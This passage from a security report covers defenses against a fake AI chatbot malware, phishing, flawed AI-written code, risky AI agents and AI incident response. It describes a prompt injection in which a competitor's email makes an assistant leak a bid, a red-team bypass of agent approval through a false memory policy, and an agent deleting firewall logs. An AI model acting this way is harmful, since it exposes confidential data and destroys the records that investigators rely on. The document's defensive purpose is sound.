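An approved-software list can fail if its rules are too loose. A rule that trusted every validly signed program would have allowed Jacky to run. The list would also have allowed Jacky if an IT worker had approved a request for it after seeing a valid signature and a clean VirusTotal result.

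Node.js is a further problem on developers' computers. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* explains that some programs run scripts without checking whether the list allows them, so approving such a program means approving every script it runs. Microsoft gives Java and Python engines as examples and advises customers to ask the makers of other engines how theirs behave. If Node.js behaves the same way, a company that approves it by publisher would also approve the genuine copy that comes with Jacky. The list could still block the installer, but a hidden script already on the computer could keep running.

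MITRE's *Execution Prevention*, guidance from a US nonprofit that catalogs attack techniques, recommends blocking scripting engines where people don't need them. Blocking them is easy in an accounts department but impractical for a team that builds websites.

The list also takes work to maintain. If 2,000 employees each requested one new program a year and each took half an hour to check, that would be 1,000 hours of work, more than half one person's working year. Updates add to the work because each new version has a new hash. An organization that lacks time for the checks will be tempted to approve everything.

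Removing employees' administrator rights is a more common way to limit installation, but it would not have stopped Jacky, which installs in the user's own profile. It still helps after an infection, because the backdoor can generally do only what the employee's account can. To keep Jacky out, the organization would have to block either installation in user profiles or installer downloads. A download block could miss an installer inside a compressed archive or on a USB stick. According to Red Canary, the best defense against JustAskJacky is to combine restrictions on downloads and installations with known safe software for each job, but this is also the most challenging defense.

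Certificate revocation would come too late for anyone who had already installed Jacky. An organization can still find infections by searching its computers for programs signed by the companies whose certificates Sectigo revoked. This search would find old copies of Jacky, but not a new one signed by a company nobody has reported.

Red Canary suggests an alert for when a Windows command window creates a scheduled task from a settings file in the user's local application folder. The alert would go off during installation, probably before the operators had sent any commands. It doesn't depend on the program's name, its signer or the task's name, so the operators could not have avoided it just by renaming the task "Application Maintenance", as they did in February 2026. They could avoid it by creating the task without a command window.

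Red Canary's published rule may produce many false alarms, though Red Canary gives no false-alarm rate. The rule joins its last four search terms with "or", so a command that mentions the user's local application folder could match even if it doesn't create a task. Requiring all four terms would fit the description better. An alert raised on a Friday evening also won't help if nobody reads it until Monday.

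A network monitor could look for the "api" addresses that JustAskJacky contacts. If the organization keeps its logs, it can also find computers that contacted such an address months ago. But not every related program uses that pattern, and the operators can change it at any time. A monitor on the office network may also miss a laptop that connects from home.

Blocking the address would cut off the backdoor's commands. If G DATA is right that the same server supplies the chatbot's answers, Jacky would also stop answering questions. If the employee reported this to IT, it could help them find the infected computer.

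None of these controls automatically covers browser extensions or AI agents' skills. Windows detects only the approved browser or agent, so the organization needs a separate list of approved add-ons.

### Do bans push employees toward unapproved tools?

Goyal (2026) argued in *Cracking down on shadow AI is making your business less secure* that banning unapproved AI increases security risks. For example, an employee who can't open ChatGPT at work might search for a free alternative, find Jacky, and tell no one when the computer starts behaving strangely.

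Bans certainly don't stop all use of AI tools. Udinmwen (2026), in *Several workers admit to using ChatGPT and similar tools secretly*, reported that two-thirds of office workers admitted secretly using banned AI tools, and that some had put confidential data into public ones. The survey figure alone can't show whether bans reduce use or increase it, because that depends on how many of those workers would have used the tools without a ban. If 90% would have, the ban reduced use, but if only half would have, the ban increased it.

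Offering approved tools has some support. *Shadow AI is actually the symptom* (Hale, 2026) linked unapproved AI use to failures in workplace policies, tools and training. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) also linked it to employers' slow progress on training and oversight.

Supplying more AI doesn't seem to be enough to stop workers from using unapproved tools, though. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reported in October that half of workers used such tools every month even as companies supplied more AI. An employee may prefer the chatbot they use at home, or find that the approved one can't do what they need. The figure also lacks a comparison, so unapproved use might have been even higher without the approved tools.

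These surveys measure the use of unapproved AI, much of which may be real ChatGPT or Claude. The risk from JustAskJacky depends mainly on how many employees install unknown programs, and a company could reduce that number without changing how many use ChatGPT on their phones. An approved-software list blocks JustAskJacky on a work computer even if employees ignore a written ban.

For a company that blocks unknown programs, cost is the main reason not to offer a good assistant as well. Red Canary recommends doing both. The assistant still needs its own limits, because EchoLeak worked against an approved Microsoft product.

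### Phishing-resistant logins

An approved-software list would not have stopped the fake Claude appeal, because the victim didn't need to install anything. Multifactor authentication, which asks for proof of identity besides a password, helps only if a fake sign-in page can't pass that proof on to the real site, as it can with a one-time code.

A passkey prevents this by tying the login to a web address. When the employee sets it up, their phone or computer creates a secret key for the real Microsoft site. At each login, the site sends a random challenge, and the device uses the key to answer it only if the browser is at the real site's address. The fake page has a different address, so the device won't answer, even if the employee is fooled.

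Microsoft recommended multifactor authentication for all accounts and mentioned passkeys, but singled out privileged accounts, such as administrators', for phishing-resistant methods. Ordinary employees need these methods too, because even a salesperson's mailbox may contain contracts and customer lists. Everyone would need a compatible device, and the company would need a secure way to restore access when someone loses theirs. If the company lets people fall back on a text-message code, an attacker can ask them for the code instead.

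Some attacks get around passkeys. Microsoft described one in which the attacker tricked a user into starting a device-code login, a legitimate way to sign in on devices that are awkward to type on. The victim approves the login on Microsoft's real site, so a passkey works normally, but the approval signs in the attacker's device. Companies can turn off device-code login for employees who don't need it.

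Microsoft's security software stopped that attack within four minutes, before the attacker could redirect anyone's pay. Microsoft also said the software was disrupting more than 45,000 attacks a month that used login-interception pages. Microsoft didn't report how many attacks the software missed, so these figures don't give a success rate.

Passkeys don't protect someone who enters a card number on a fake ChatGPT billing page, and an infostealer can steal a browser session even after a secure login.

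### Testing AI-written code

Surikov's experiment with four Claude models also measured how well they could repair their first drafts. A second AI model reviewed each program, the first model tried to fix the problems, and the same two static scanners checked the result. Surikov ran this process 80 times. In half of the runs, the model also saw the scanners' first findings.

| Information given to the model | Average findings before | Average findings after | Reduction |
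|---|---|---|---|
| The second model's review and security guidance | 1.34 | 0.78 | 42% |
| The same, plus the scanners' findings | 1.34 | About 0.58 | 57% |

The 57% reduction is partly a result of giving the model the scanners' findings and then using the same scanners to grade its fixes. The 42% figure is a fairer measure of improvement, although it also covers only flaws that these scanners can detect.

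Between 15% and 22% of the fixes introduced at least one new type of problem, so a team has to scan again after each repair. Even with the scanners' findings, only 65% to 75% of the programs ended up with nothing flagged, depending on the model. Opus 4.8 wrote the cleanest first drafts, but Sonnet 4.6 had the fewest findings after repair.

The grading counted only scanner findings, so a fix could pass even if it broke the program. A company also needs to test whether the program still works and whether it resists attacks while it runs, as the Last Secure Code Benchmark did.

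Asking for secure code takes less effort than repairing it, and adding even one sentence to the prompt helped on that benchmark. Surikov cites an earlier study in which detailed instructions cut flaws by 94.5%. Those instructions included advice specific to each task's weakness, which is hard to provide in ordinary work because developers often don't know in advance which mistake the model will make.

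Human review is most valuable where finding a flaw depends on understanding what the business intended. Suppose an AI writes a page that shows customers their invoices. A scanner can check whether the database request is safe, but may miss that changing the invoice number in the web address shows another customer's bill. A reviewer who logs in as one customer and tries to open another's invoice would find the problem in a minute. Human review slows releases, particularly if AI produces code faster than people can review it.

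### Limits on AI agents

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, announced the joint guidance on 1 May 2026. The US National Security Agency and agencies in Canada, New Zealand and Britain also co-wrote it.

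In one example, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it permission to change files on every computer. Someone outside the IT group asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent does both, deleting records that investigators might need. If the agent had permission only to install updates, the second request would fail.

The same approach would have helped the furniture company whose assistant leaked a hotel bid after reading a competitor's email:

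- **Limited data access:** The assistant can open the sales manager's mail but not the folder of bids. She has to attach a bid herself when she wants help with one.
- **Limited permissions:** It can draft emails but not send them, and it can't load images from outside websites.
- **Human approval:** If it needs to send something outside the company, it shows her the recipient and the full message first.

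Approval alone would not have stopped that leak, because her browser loaded the image automatically. Approval works only for actions that the system treats as needing it. The agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions require approval. This is a sensible precaution, because Microsoft's red team bypassed approval using a false policy in an agent's memory.

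People can also approve requests they should refuse. If the assistant asks the sales manager about every email it opens, she will probably start clicking "yes" without reading. She is more likely to notice something wrong if it asks only before sending company data to a new recipient.

The agencies also recommend a list of approved tools for agents, which could keep out malicious skills. Short-lived login credentials would limit the damage from malware like s1ngularity, because a stolen key would soon stop working. Agents should not be able to change their own activity logs.

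The agencies don't say how many attacks these recommendations prevent. They acknowledge that methods for testing agents' security are still developing and can miss important problems. They also ask organizations to put containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. Many companies will find that hard to accept, because an agent that can't access anything sensitive can't do much of the work they bought it for.

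### What investigators need after an AI incident

A responder who finds Jacky can examine the installer, the scheduled task and the network logs. When an attacker has manipulated a legitimate assistant, there may be no malicious program to find, so the responder needs to know who used the assistant and what it read, answered and did.

Microsoft's *Incident response for AI*, published in April 2026, explains why ordinary methods may not be enough. Investigators often recreate the conditions of a failure to find its cause, and again to prove they have fixed it. But an AI model may answer the same prompt differently the next day, so one safe answer is weak evidence of a fix. Many organizations also don't record signs of trouble specific to AI, such as a sudden change in a model's answers after an update.

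Privacy protections can leave even less of a record, because AI systems often keep few logs, delete them quickly or remove users' identities. Microsoft advised organizations to settle this conflict between privacy and record-keeping before an incident, since missing logs can't be recovered afterward.

Microsoft (2026) announced a more detailed investigation playbook on 9 June, six days after the London talk. It covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Azure AI, and its method has three steps. For the furniture company, they might look like this:

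1. **Scope:** The investigator finds that the sales manager used Copilot at 3:10 p.m. to summarize her mail.
2. **Context:** The records show that Copilot opened the competitor's email and the hotel bid during the same request. A summary of new mail should not have needed the bid.
3. **Signal:** The investigator checks for security alerts, such as a possible prompt injection, and compares them with that activity.

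However, according to TechInformed, Microsoft's audit logs don't contain the full text of prompts and answers, so investigators have to get that from separate tools. They would also need to preserve the competitor's email, because it contains the hidden instruction. If the sales manager has deleted the email and the company hasn't kept a copy, investigators might know that Copilot opened the bid but not why.

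The playbook treats a jailbreak alert as a possible attack, not a confirmed one. It suggests checking anyone with more than 50 Copilot events in an hour, but heavy users and automated tasks can also exceed that number. A combination of events can be more informative than a single one. If an Azure AI model reveals a login credential and somebody lists the account's access keys within an hour, an attacker may be using that credential. The company should replace any revealed credential, even if nobody seems to have used it.

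Investigators also need to know which agents exist, how the company configured them, what data they may open and whether they stayed within those limits. The playbook includes searches for agents that people can use without signing in. If one of those leaks a file, investigators may be able to identify the agent from the log but not the person who instructed it.

Following the playbook requires several Microsoft security products, including Purview and Sentinel, so part of the advice amounts to a list of products to buy. The playbook won't help much with an employee who used a personal ChatGPT account, and even less with someone who typed company secrets into Jacky. TechInformed described a separate Microsoft Incident Response playbook for detecting prompt abuse in AI tools already in use.

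Investigators should act before they have a complete explanation. Microsoft's April post recommended blocking known harmful inputs or restricting access within the first hour, extending those blocks to similar attacks over the next day, and then fixing the underlying problem. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* adds that a company should be able to take at least one containment step within 60 minutes and rehearse an AI incident every year. These are targets, and there is no published evidence of how much harm they prevent.

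Deciding how long to keep the records is harder. A company that deletes prompts after 30 days will have little to examine if it discovers an intrusion three months later. Keeping them for a year would help its investigators, but any attacker who broke in could also read a year of employees' conversations with the assistant about contracts, salaries and complaints.
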